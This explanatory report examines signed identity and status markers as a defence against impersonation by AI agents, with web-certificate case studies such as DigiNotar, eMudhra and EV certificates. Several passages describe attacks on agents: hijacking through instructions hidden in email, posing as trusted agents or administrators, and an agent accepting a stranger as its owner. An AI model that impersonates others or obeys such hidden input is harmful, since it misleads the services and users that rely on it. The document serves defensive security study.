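# Signed identity and status markers as a safeguard against impersonation by AI agents

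## What a signed marker proves, and what an impostor can still do

Agent impersonation happens when an AI agent, or someone using one, passes as something else or claims a status it does not have. For example, a chatbot may pose as a bank, or a shopping program may claim it is authorized to pay when it is not. One proposed safeguard is the signed marker, a statement about an entity with a cryptographic signature attached. Anyone with the right public key can check who made the statement and that nobody has altered it. Web browsers already use signed markers to tell a bank's site from a copy of it. Companies and standards bodies are now building similar systems for AI agents.

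An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as browsing, buying or writing to other systems. Its operator is the company or person that runs it and answers for it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stress that agents make decisions and act "with limited human supervision". To see how agents fare among strangers, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave a handful of them email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the power to run commands, then had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them.

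### Forms of agent impersonation

The simplest trick is to use a false name. Chatbots can copy the language and interface of a bank or government agency to collect people's login details, and as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out, the impersonation only has to be convincing for a moment. An agent can also present itself to a website as an ordinary browser. Agents can be fooled too. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists attackers who pose as a trusted agent so that other agents, services or users will act on their messages. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, one agent accepted a stranger as its owner based on a display name.

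An agent can give its true name and still claim a false status. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* describes an attacker who edits an agent's descriptive data so that the agent claims to be an administrator, and the system then gives it access to tools and files reserved for administrators.

Other impostors steal the secret keys or tokens that agents use to identify themselves to services and to each other. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries warn that attackers can steal these credentials when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them badly. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, they often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many users also give an agent their own login, and a website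 may then struggle to tell the agent from the person.

An attacker can also hijack a genuine agent without making a false claim or stealing a key. The agent keeps its valid credentials, but hostile input, such as instructions hidden in an email, now steers what it does.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Suppose a hospital's booking agent writes to a pharmacy asking it to set aside medicine for a patient to collect on Thursday. The pharmacy has never dealt with this hospital, and anyone could have typed the hospital's name at the end of the message.

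A password would help a little, but the agent has to reveal it to use it, and anyone who sees it can use it too. Many agents today rely on API keys and bearer tokens, which have the same weakness because they are strings of characters that give access to a service to anyone who presents them. NIST notes that these keys and tokens do not prove identity.

Digital signatures avoid the handover. The hospital's software generates a pair of linked keys, which are large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The agent uses the private key to compute a signature, a number that depends on both the key and the message. The pharmacy uses the public key, which cannot produce signatures, to check that the signature matches the message.

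A example with small numbers shows how RSA, a widely used signature scheme, works. Two prime numbers, 3 and 11, are multiplied to get 33. The public key consists of 33 and a second number, 3. The private key is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Only someone who knows the two primes can do that calculation. The agent's software first condenses its message into a short fingerprint, known as a hash, which in this example is 4. The software then raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The pharmacy's software raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 4. This matches the fingerprint it computed from the message it received, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the message on the way, the fingerprint would almost certainly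 differ and the check would fail.

Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and find the private key. Real RSA keys commonly use a product more than 600 digits long, and no publicly known method can split a properly made one in a practical amount of time.

At this point the pharmacy knows that the sender holds the private key matching a certain public key, but not whose key it is. An impostor can generate its own key pair in moments, write the hospital's name on an order and sign it, and the signature will verify. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) proposes an identity scheme for agents and assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost.

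The pharmacy needs a certificate, which is a signed marker that ties a public key to a name. It contains the name, the key, an expiry date and the signature of a third party who vouches that the name and key belong together. Ramil and colleagues use the standard terms for the three roles: the issuer signs the marker, the holder is the party it describes (here the hospital), and the verifier checks it (here the pharmacy). A certificate authority is an issuer that browsers and other software trust by default, because the software's makers have put the authority's public key on a built-in list.

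There are usually several links between that list and the message. The authority uses its listed key, the root key, only to sign certificates for a few intermediate keys, and those sign the certificates of customers such as the hospital. The hospital can then sign a statement that a particular key belongs to its booking agent. To check this chain of trust, the pharmacy's software uses the hospital's key to check the agent's, the intermediate key to check the hospital's, and the root key to check the intermediate key. It also checks that nothing has expired and that the name in the certificate is the name the agent gave. The issuers, certificates, rules and software together are called public key infrastructure, or PKI. It lets two strangers deal with each other, but both must trust every issuer on the list.

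A signature alone does not prevent replay, in which an eavesdropper records a signed order and sends it again later. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for agents, describes a remedy. Every request needs a fresh signature over its address, the time and a number that the agent uses only once, so an eavesdropper who copies a request gains nothing without the private key.

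When every check succeeds, the pharmacy has good reason to believe that someone with access to the agent's private key just signed this exact message and that a trusted issuer had vouched for the hospital's key, but the checks don't show whether the patient exists.

The pharmacy example is also harder than most of what companies do with agents now. Within one organisation, the computers that run agents can confirm the agents' identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the difficulty that arises when agents cross into other organisations, where no such shared trust exists. Booth and colleagues limit their first project to agents inside enterprises and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

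### Identity markers and status markers

The hospital's certificate is an identity marker because it gives the holder's name. A status marker records what the holder is entitled to, such as protection in war or authority to pay. If the booking agent asks for a controlled drug, the pharmacy will want to know whether the hospital may order it. The certificate authority doesn't know this, but a health regulator would, and could sign a status marker recording that permission.

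Identity and status markers therefore tend to need different issuers, and they go out of date for different reasons. For example, a hospital may lose its licence without changing its name. A status marker need not name its holder, so the pharmacy could accept proof that a customer is a licensed hospital without learning which one. Delegation, a signed grant that lets one party act for another within stated limits, also produces status markers. The hospital might authorise its agent to reserve medicines but not to buy them.

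An impostor can easily exploit a verifier that confuses identity with status. A fraudster can register a company, obtain a certificate in that company's true name and then claim that it is a licensed wholesaler. A verifier that checks only the certificate confirms the company's name but not its licence. Status is also harder to carry between organisations. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a service receiving an agent from elsewhere typically has no shared scheme for interpreting the permissions on its token, so even an honest and correctly signed statement of authority may be of little use to that service.

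### Six conditions for stopping an impostor

A signed marker stops an impostor only if six things hold. The table applies each to the hospital and the pharmacy.

| Condition | What must hold | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Nobody can forge the signature. | An attacker calculates the hospital's private key from its public key, or finds a second message that fits an existing signature. |
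| Issuance | Only entitled parties get the marker. | An issuer, deceived or broken into, signs a certificate that puts the hospital's name on an impostor's key. |
| Custody | The private key stays with its owner. | A thief finds the key in a log file and signs orders as the hospital. |
| Withdrawal | The issuer withdraws a bad marker in time. | The hospital reports the theft, but the pharmacy's software goes on accepting the old certificate until it expires. |
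| Checking | Verifiers check the marker and act on the result, including when it is missing. | The pharmacy also fills unsigned orders, so the impostor sends one without a marker. |
| Conduct | The holder behaves as the marker implies. | The hospital's own agent, hijacked but holding a valid key, places a false order. |

Signing a marker for a party not entitled to it is called mis-issuance, and the use of a private key by someone other than its owner is called key compromise. Withdrawing a marker before it expires is usually called revocation.

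Different parties are responsible for meeting these conditions. The hospital can guard its key perfectly and still be impersonated because an issuer it has never dealt with signed a certificate for an impostor, or because the pharmacy didn't check the signature. Strength in one place doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a longer key doesn't help if the verifier accepts unsigned orders.

Many organisations manage their agents' keys poorly. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent parties with their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. When several agents share a key, the credential doesn't show which one acted, and anyone who steals it can pose as any of them.

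Credentials are also hard to withdraw, because an agent's task can run for hours or days across several services without a new login. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a token may stay valid long after the reasons for issuing it have gone, and that the services that accept it usually have no direct connection to the issuer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related failure, in which a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up and an attacker later exploits the outdated approval. As CyberScoop reported, the agencies recommend giving each agent a cryptographically secured identity and credentials that expire quickly, which limits the damage from an unnoticed theft.

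Standards bodies have not settled how to do this. Booth and colleagues asked the public what would count as strong authentication for an agent, and how operators should issue, update and revoke its keys. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the replies, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments.

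### Why an agent is harder to authenticate than a person

Authenticating someone means checking that they are who they claim to be. Otsuka and colleagues explain that for people, this rests on something the person is (a fingerprint), has (a phone) or knows (a password), all of which lead back to one body that nobody can duplicate. An agent has no body, and its model, instructions, memory and keys are all files that anyone with access can copy.

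The owner of a copied key may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place and still works, whereas someone who loses a passport will notice sooner or later. Questioning the agent does not help either. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), a proposal for moving agents between models and servers, points out that two copies can hold identical memories and give identical answers about who they are. The proposal therefore relies on an outside record of which copy has authority to continue.

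Otsuka and colleagues also describe deliberate copying, in which an operator runs hundreds of instances under one identity to swing a vote or inflate a reputation score. If all the copies share a key, revoking it cuts off the legitimate ones too. Issuing a separate short-lived key to each running copy eases that problem. Special hardware can also tie a key to one protected environment, which makes cloning harder, though Otsuka and colleagues judge that it does not rule cloning out.

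The other difference is that an agent's behaviour can change while its key stays the same. A passport doesn't guarantee its holder's conduct either, but people seldom change completely within a day, whereas an operator can replace the model behind an agent in minutes. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the model. They gave three different models the same persona, memories and rules, and ran 5,760 trials across 12 regulated fields. In each trial they asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a case to decide, and then challenged its decision. A separate model scored the answers.

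All three models produced promises to follow the rules, but their decisions under pressure differed, significantly for some pairs and not for others. The persona and memory files greatly improved compliance on one model and made almost no difference on the other two. Kang and colleagues did not study keys, and obedience to workplace policy is only one part of behaviour. But an ordinary certificate ties a name to a key, not to a model, so it would have stayed valid through each of these swaps.

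One answer is to include a fingerprint of the model in the marker, which should make the marker invalid if the model is swapped. Ramil and colleagues do this and also check the agent's behaviour over time against what its declared model should produce. The fingerprint cannot reveal a hijacking, because hostile input leaves the model's files unchanged. The behavioural check covers only the agent's actions, which may look normal until the harm is done. *Governable Individuals* (2026) describes a further problem with agents that keep learning. A credential fixes the agent's permissions on the day it is granted, and nothing prompts a review when the agent later gains a new ability.

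*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agent identity across organisations, acknowledges that limit. Its table of attacks includes some that the design does not address. It leaves those to separate integrity checks or to the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its makers and operators intend.

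## Web certificates: the DigiNotar breach and its aftermath

Websites have identified themselves with certificates since the 1990s, and investigators have documented many of the failures in detail. A browser checks a bank's site much as the pharmacy in the earlier example checked the hospital, except that the name in the certificate is the site's address. Before signing, the authority is supposed to confirm that the applicant controls that address, for instance by asking the applicant to place a particular file there. Some certificates also state a company's name, but ordinary ones state only the address.

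In 2011 an intruder used the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to sign hundreds of certificates for other people's websites. The case led to the public logs that browsers now rely on to expose bad certificates.

### The break-in

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. Browsers around the world trusted its certificates, and it also issued certificates for Dutch government services and for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch security company Fox-IT in *Black Tulip*, using disk images of 265 computers. The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. The servers that issued certificates were in a separate part of the network that nobody could reach directly from the internet, but the intruder reached it on 1 July by relaying connections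 through computers they already controlled. They began trying to create a false certificate the next day and succeeded on 10 July.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a device that makes signatures without revealing the key, and staff had to insert a smartcard to activate a key. Once a key was active, an intruder who controlled the issuing software could have the device sign false certificates without needing a copy of the key. DigiNotar could produce almost no records of when staff had used the cards, but logs showed that some servers had signed routine lists automatically, which required an active key.

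Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. The intruder had full control of all eight issuing servers, which also held the logs, and had deleted or altered some of the records. Suspicious log entries were therefore some evidence of what had happened, but their absence did not rule out misuse.

DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired an automatic test that had stopped working. The test compared issued certificates against the company's office records, and they didn't match. Staff revoked the false certificates they could find, and by the end of the month they believed the incident was over. The public knew nothing about it until late August.

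### Interception in Iran

The staff had missed a certificate that covered every address ending in google.com and was valid for two years. Its only trace on DigiNotar's servers was a serial number in a deleted file. From 4 August someone used it to intercept massive amounts of traffic between Google and its users in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely planted false entries in the servers that translate site names into numeric addresses, so that people who typed Google's address reached a copy. The certificate made the copy look genuine by preventing the browser warning it would otherwise have set off. The attacker could then collect passwords, read email and use a victim's mailbox to reset passwords at Facebook and Twitter.

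Investigators could estimate the number of victims because many browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's status service received such queries about the Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses and returned "good" 654,313 times. About 95% of the queries came from Iran, and most of the rest came from proxies and similar services that relay traffic through other countries. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people, since several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers sent no queries.

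The service had a list of revoked certificates, and its standard response for any serial number it did not recognise was "good", so these replies were not a malfunction. On 1 September, DigiNotar followed Fox-IT's advice and made the service report every certificate missing from the company's records as revoked.

An extra check in one browser, Google's Chrome, exposed the attack. Chrome had a built-in rule about which certificates to accept for Google's own sites, a technique known as pinning, and the false certificate failed it. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was blocking the site. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the following evening, 50 days after issuing it. Google could add the check easily because it made both the browser and the website. Most other sites had no such check, and a false certificate for a hospital or a small bank might have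 gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Why Dutch government services suffered too

Revoking the 531 known certificates would not have been enough. DigiNotar's software could probably produce a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, so outsiders might be unable to tell them apart. One of the eight servers issued the government's certificates, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found serial numbers on it that matched nothing in the company's records. Nobody could prove or rule out that the intruder had forged a government certificate.

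On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and took over its operations. Sterling (2011), in *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed*, reported for the Associated Press that the government could no longer guarantee the security of its websites, which millions of people used. Officials did not go as far as telling the public to avoid them. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom reported in *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) that the government had decided to switch to certificates from other authorities.

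Replacing the certificates took time because each site, and each system that exchanged data with it, needed a new one before the old one could be safely revoked. DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September. Most of its other public certificates lasted until 1 November, and even then the tax administration kept some in use, added other security measures and accepted the remaining risk. A court had already declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. Its customers also included lawyers, notaries and court officers, who had to replace their certificates even though they had kept their own keys safe.

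### Why one weak authority endangers every site

Google had not asked DigiNotar for a certificate, and choosing a more careful authority would not have protected it. With few exceptions, a browser accepts a certificate for any address from any authority on its list, so a site's security depends on all of those authorities, including the ones its owner never dealt with.

The risk therefore grows with the length of the list, and a long list can be unreliable as a whole even if each authority on it is fairly reliable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a browser lists 100 authorities and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that none is breached that year is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 63%.

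Authorities have this power regardless of their size. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that provides free certificates, accounted for about 47% of all certificates issued, while a Croatian authority called Fina accounted for less than 0.00002%, with some 201 certificates in use. Software that trusts both will accept a false certificate for a bank from either one. Browser makers can disagree about which authorities to trust, and Microsoft trusted Fina while Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not.

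Attackers can also sometimes forge a trusted certificate without breaking into the authority's servers. Researchers have done this by exploiting a weak hash function.

### How Certificate Transparency works

In 2011 a false certificate could stay secret, because only the authority, the attacker and the victims ever saw it. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs meant to end that secrecy. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a post by the internet infrastructure company, describes the DigiNotar hack as the wake-up call behind it. Several independent organisations run the logs. A certificate normally passes through them like this:

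1. The authority checks the applicant, drafts the certificate and sends the draft to the logs.
2. Each log sends back a signed timestamp. This is a promise, signed with the log's own key, that the log received the draft at that moment and will publish it within a set time, typically a day.
3. The authority adds the timestamps to the certificate, signs it and hands it to the site.
4. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the timestamps as well as the authority's signature. Many browsers require proof from at least two logs and refuse the certificate without it.
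5. Programs called monitors read every new log entry and alert site owners when a certificate for one of their addresses appears.

The system would be of little use if a log's operator could secretly remove an entry. To prevent that, the log's software computes a hash of each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which the operator signs. Eight entries take three rounds (eight hashes become four, then two, then one). Changing or deleting an old entry would change the final hash, so anyone who had kept an earlier signed hash could detect the change. Proving that an entry is in the log takes only one extra hash per round, or about 30 for a log with a billion entries.

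The logs would have made the attack with the false Google certificate harder to sustain. Browsers that require timestamps would have refused the certificate if the intruder had kept it out of the logs. If the intruder had logged it, Google could have seen it around 10 July, more than three weeks before the mass interception began.

Even with certificate logs, DigiNotar would still have signed the false certificate. The logs accept both false and genuine certificates because they cannot check whether Google authorised them. Cloudflare says explicitly that the logs are meant to detect mis-issuance after it happens. A false certificate keeps working until somebody reads the log entry, recognises it as false and gets browsers to reject it.

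### The false certificates for 1.1.1.1

An incident in 2025 tested how well that works. Cloudflare runs a free service at the numeric address 1.1.1.1 that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said its staff had entered the wrong address while testing their systems. The certificates named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and listed site names such as test5.hr, most of them unregistered. A proper check of who controlled these addresses would have prevented all twelve certificates from being issued.

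Fina revoked five of the twelve within 33 minutes. The other seven stayed valid for between 9 and 102 days.

All twelve certificates were in the public logs, and the first had been there for more than 18 months when someone raised the problem on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two people then reported it to Cloudflare through its official channel for security problems, but staff misjudged both reports. The company began investigating on 3 September, after a message titled *Incident Report* appeared on a public mailing list about Certificate Transparency.

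Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice, since it runs certificate logs and sells customers a service that monitors them. It admitted that its monitor failed to raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It also had so many domains and legitimate certificates that staff could not review every certificate by hand, and it had not enabled alerts for some domains because the alerts were so noisy. A small company has fewer domains to watch but probably has no one assigned to watch them.

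Once Cloudflare acted, the response was quick. Microsoft told Cloudflare that evening, about nine hours after the first notice, that it was blocking the certificates. Fina revoked the remaining ones the next morning. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said that it had kept the private keys in its own systems and destroyed them, but Cloudflare had no way to check this.

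The discovery also involved luck. Browsers require signed timestamps, but most programs that use a service like 1.1.1.1 do not, so those programs would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina had not logged them. The same gap affects AI agents because many of them connect to websites through software libraries instead of a browser, and these libraries often don't require timestamps.

### Removing an authority from the list

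Browser makers can punish an authority by no longer trusting its certificates. After the DigiNotar breach they had to do this suddenly, with the consequences described above. More recently they have preferred to set a cut-off date. Cloudflare reported that Chrome and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, would stop trusting website certificates that Entrust, another authority, issued after November 2024, because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. Entrust arranged to keep supplying certificates with help from a different authority, SSL.com. Its customers could keep their old certificates until they expired, which gave them time to switch.

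In October 2026 the Indian authority eMudhra needed both treatments. On 17 October a researcher reported to Google that eight of eMudhra's intermediate keys, which sign customers' certificates, were guessable. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that eMudhra had generated the keys with too little randomness, which let anyone forge a certificate for any website. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that one private key, which should have been a random number of 384 binary digits, was the number 4. Two others were 56 and 115. Finding them took less than a second, according to *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026).

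eMudhra had created the keys in April 2025 at a formal ceremony, and blamed a flaw in one step of the procedure. Two independent audits failed to catch the problem in the 18 months that followed. Two of the eight keys did not even concern websites. They belonged to authorities that certify software publishers, as Kumar (2026), in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*, reported, and India's cybersecurity agency warned that malicious software could appear to come from a trusted publisher. eMudhra said that it had revoked the affected certificates within 14 hours and knew of no misuse.

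Chrome blocked the weak website keys at once. Deciding what to do about eMudhra's other certificates was harder, because there was no direct evidence of a fault in them. The Chrome Root Program, which manages Chrome's list, wrote in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger ended with the eight keys. Chrome would therefore reject certificates under eMudhra's remaining root key if their earliest signed timestamp was later than 16 November 2026, and keep accepting older ones. The timestamp is a good cut-off because it comes from a log that someone else runs, whereas an authority fills in the dates on its own certificates and could backdate them.

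A cut-off date spares honest customers, but it only makes sense if the certificates already in circulation are probably sound, which nobody could assume at DigiNotar. The size of the authority also matters. eMudhra, which said that certificates brought in only 1% of its revenue, left the business. If browsers suddenly dropped an authority with almost half the market, visitors to a large part of the web would see security warnings, so browser makers would presumably hesitate even with good cause.

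Software other than browsers also has to be updated. Brian Fox, co-founder of the security company Sonatype, told Greig that dozens of other products contain their own lists of trusted authorities, and that most organisations have no inventory of them. Old software that does not check for revocation may keep trusting eMudhra's weak keys until someone updates it.

### Why revocation works poorly

Revocation should in principle deal with both false certificates and stolen keys, but it works only if the owner notices the problem and asks for revocation, the authority revokes the certificate, and notice of the revocation reaches every verifier.

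The Heartbleed bug showed how often certificate owners fail to request revocation. Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software on many web servers. It let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which sometimes included the private key. An attack normally left no trace in the logs, so operators could not tell whether their keys had been stolen. The safe course was to install the fix, generate a new key, obtain a new certificate and revoke the old one. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) tracked the certificates of the million most popular websites. Three weeks after the announcement, more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and more than 87% had not been revoked. Revocations also fell sharply at weekends, even in the first days, which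 suggests that people were revoking certificates by hand during office hours.

Authorities can also be slow to revoke certificates. The CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, requires an authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in certain serious cases. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) acknowledges that authorities do not consistently meet this deadline, even when everyone knows exactly which certificates are affected.

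News of a revocation then has to reach the verifiers. Traditionally, an authority either publishes a signed list of revoked serial numbers for browsers to download or runs an online service, as DigiNotar did, that reports the status of one certificate at a time. Online checks slow down web pages, since a page may load material from dozens of sites and need a check for each. When no response comes, most browsers have traditionally opened the page anyway, because otherwise a fault at the authority would make all its customers' sites unreachable. An attacker who can intercept a victim's traffic can usually block the status query too, so the check tends to fail during the attacks it is meant to stop.

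Online checks also tell the certificate authority which site someone at a particular internet address is visiting, as Aas (2025) explained in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. Let's Encrypt switched off its status service on 6 August 2025 mainly for that reason. It did not keep this information, but a court or government could have forced it to. At its busiest, the service handled about 340 billion queries a month. heise online's *Schedule published* reports that the CA/Browser Forum had already made online status checks optional and published lists compulsory. Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, announced in *October 2025* (2025) that its status service would end on 1 May 2026.

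Browser makers have partly solved the delivery problem by sending out block lists. Google noted that Chrome's list blocked the weak eMudhra keys without a browser update or restart. This works well for a handful of urgent cases in an up-to-date browser, but it doesn't stop certificates that nobody has reported or protect the software Fox was worried about.

### Cutting the lifetime of certificates

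A verifier can check an expiry date with just a clock and needs none of this machinery. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of website certificates from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour, including eMudhra, which generated its weak keys that same month, and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also supported the change.

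If a thief steals a private key at a random moment in a certificate's lifetime and nobody checks for revocation, the thief can use the key for half of that lifetime on average, or 199 days for a 398-day certificate and about 24 days for a 47-day one. The table combines these averages with the schedule that the security researcher Scott Helme set out in *Shorter certificates are coming* after the vote.

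| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average time a stolen key stays usable |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 to 14 March 2027 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 to 14 March 2029 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | about 24 days |

The 200-day limit is now in force. While drafting the proposal, Wilson (2024) explained in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* that the 47-day limit leaves a little slack for authorities that want to issue 45-day certificates. A site that renews a 45-day certificate after two-thirds of its lifetime gets a new one every 30 days.

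Some authorities are shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) announces a cut from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027, and to 45 in 2028. Customers can also choose six-day certificates, which have an average exposure of three days by the same calculation.

Shorter lifetimes help most when revocation works badly. If owners always discovered a theft and got every verifier to reject the certificate within seven days, a thief could use the key for an average of 6.9 days under the old limit and 6.5 days under the new one. The small reduction comes from certificates that happen to expire during that week. Shorter lifetimes are valuable mainly because many thefts go unnoticed and many verifiers never receive notice of a revocation.

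The calculation also assumes that the site generates a new key each time it renews its certificate. If the site puts the old key in the new certificate, a stolen copy of that key keeps working. If the site does generate a new key, a thief who still has access to the server can steal that one too.

False certificates are worse than stolen keys because the attacker can use them for their full lifetime. Under a 47-day limit, the false Google certificate issued on 10 July 2011 would have expired on 26 August, two days before the Gmail user's post but three weeks after the mass interception began.

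Shorter lifetimes also make certificates less likely to be out of date, since a certificate records what was true on the day of issue and the domain name may have changed hands since. The new rules also shorten the time for which an authority can rely on an earlier check of who controls an address. The limit was formerly 398 days, has already fallen to 200 (CA/Browser Forum, 2026), and will be 10 in the last stage. Frequent replacement also makes it easier to abandon a type of key that has become unsafe. For example, Google plans to stop trusting authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys in Chrome on 15 March 2027 (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026).

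Shorter certificate lifetimes mean that renewal has to be automatic. A person can replace a certificate by hand once a year, but few organisations would manage it every month for hundreds of servers, and visitors to a site that misses a renewal will see a warning. Let's Encrypt advises its users to set up alerts for failed renewals and to search their scripts for fixed renewal intervals, such as 60 or 80 days. Very short lifetimes also make sites more dependent on their certificate authority. If it stopped issuing certificates for a week, all its six-day certificates would expire before it could replace them.

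The limits in the table apply only to website certificates. Certificate authorities' own certificates last far longer, and Greig reports that the eight eMudhra certificates were not due to expire until April 2040. Someone with the private key for one of them could sign a new 47-day website certificate each time the last one expired, and software that had not received notice of the revocation would keep accepting the new certificates for another 13 years.

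## Extended validation certificates: a status marker people did not notice

DigiNotar's false certificates linked Google's name to an intruder's key. An extended validation (EV) certificate can help an impostor even when an authority issues it correctly to a company entitled to it.

A fraudster who registers a lookalike web address can get an ordinary certificate for it. Extended validation (EV) certificates, which became widely available in 2007, added the name of a legally registered company that the certificate authority had checked. Browsers displayed that name in the address bar, but Chrome and Firefox moved it out of view in 2019, after Google's researchers hid it from a large group of Chrome users and found that the users' behavior hardly changed.

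### What an EV certificate certified

According to the PKI Consortium's *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019), an article from the certificate industry, the certificate authority confirmed that the company was incorporated and in good standing. It also confirmed the company's address and phone number, and checked that the person ordering the certificate was authorized to order it. Bank of America's certificate gave the company's full name, its location in Chicago and its number in the Delaware company register, 2927442.

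The company name was an identity marker, and the special display around it was also a status marker, because only sites that had passed the longer check received it. It was easy to read too much into that status. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) note in *The Web's Identity Crisis* that EV was never intended to verify that a company was law-abiding, trustworthy or safe.

Chrome and Firefox showed the company's name and country next to the address, and Safari for a time showed the name instead of the address. EV certificates were aimed mainly at phishing, in which a fraudster copies a trusted site to collect passwords or card numbers. Someone who copied a bank's site should not have been able to get an EV certificate in the bank's name, so a careful visitor would see that the name was missing and leave. The plan therefore relied on people noticing a missing name and knowing the right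 one, which was not always the brand. The personal finance site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc."

### The second "Stripe, Inc"

In December 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The Stripe that processes online payments is a Delaware company. Each US state keeps its own company register, as *Final part of phishing with EV* explains, so registering a name in one state gives no exclusive right to it in another. Carroll then bought an EV certificate from the certificate authority Comodo. By his own account, quoted in *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018), the company cost $100, the certificate cost $77, and the work took less than an hour. The certificate arrived about 48 hours after he registered the company.

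Safari made the problem worse. In *Extended Validation is Broken*, Willison quotes Carroll's point that an attacker would not need a convincing web address, since Safari showed the company name in place of the address.

Every statement in the certificate was true, and nobody had forged a signature, stolen a key or deceived Comodo about who was applying. The certificate listed the state and registration number that distinguished the two companies, but browsers did not show them, and the country did not help because both companies were in the US. A visitor who saw "Stripe, Inc" would have wrongly assumed that there was only one company with that name.

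Comodo revoked Carroll's true but misleading certificate in March 2018, then decided that this had been a mistake. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* (2018) explains that an employee had acted because Carroll said he aimed to cause confusion and had posted a screenshot of the real Stripe site beside his own copy. Senior managers concluded that he had made no known attempt to deceive anyone with the certificate, since his site carried an essay about the problem. They apologised and offered him a new one. The dispute was about Carroll's intentions, which the checks for an EV certificate did not cover.

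DigiCert, a rival authority, refused similar requests for companies named after Stripe and Cloudflare. Rowley and Hollebeek, writing for DigiCert, concede that the researchers behind both requests had met the EV requirements. DigiCert refused the requests because the better-known companies were already its customers and had not given permission. The refusals protected the two names at DigiCert but not at Comodo.

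### What happened when Chrome hid the name

Carroll had shown that a misleading certificate was cheap to get. Earlier studies had tested whether the company name influenced people, but on only a few dozen at a time. Thompson and colleagues, all at Google, tested it in Chrome. For two weeks in January 2019, they hid the EV indicator from 1% of users of the standard version and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of copies of the browser.

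| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all page visits that went to these sites | 6.18% | 6.18% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Forms submitted per 100 page visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
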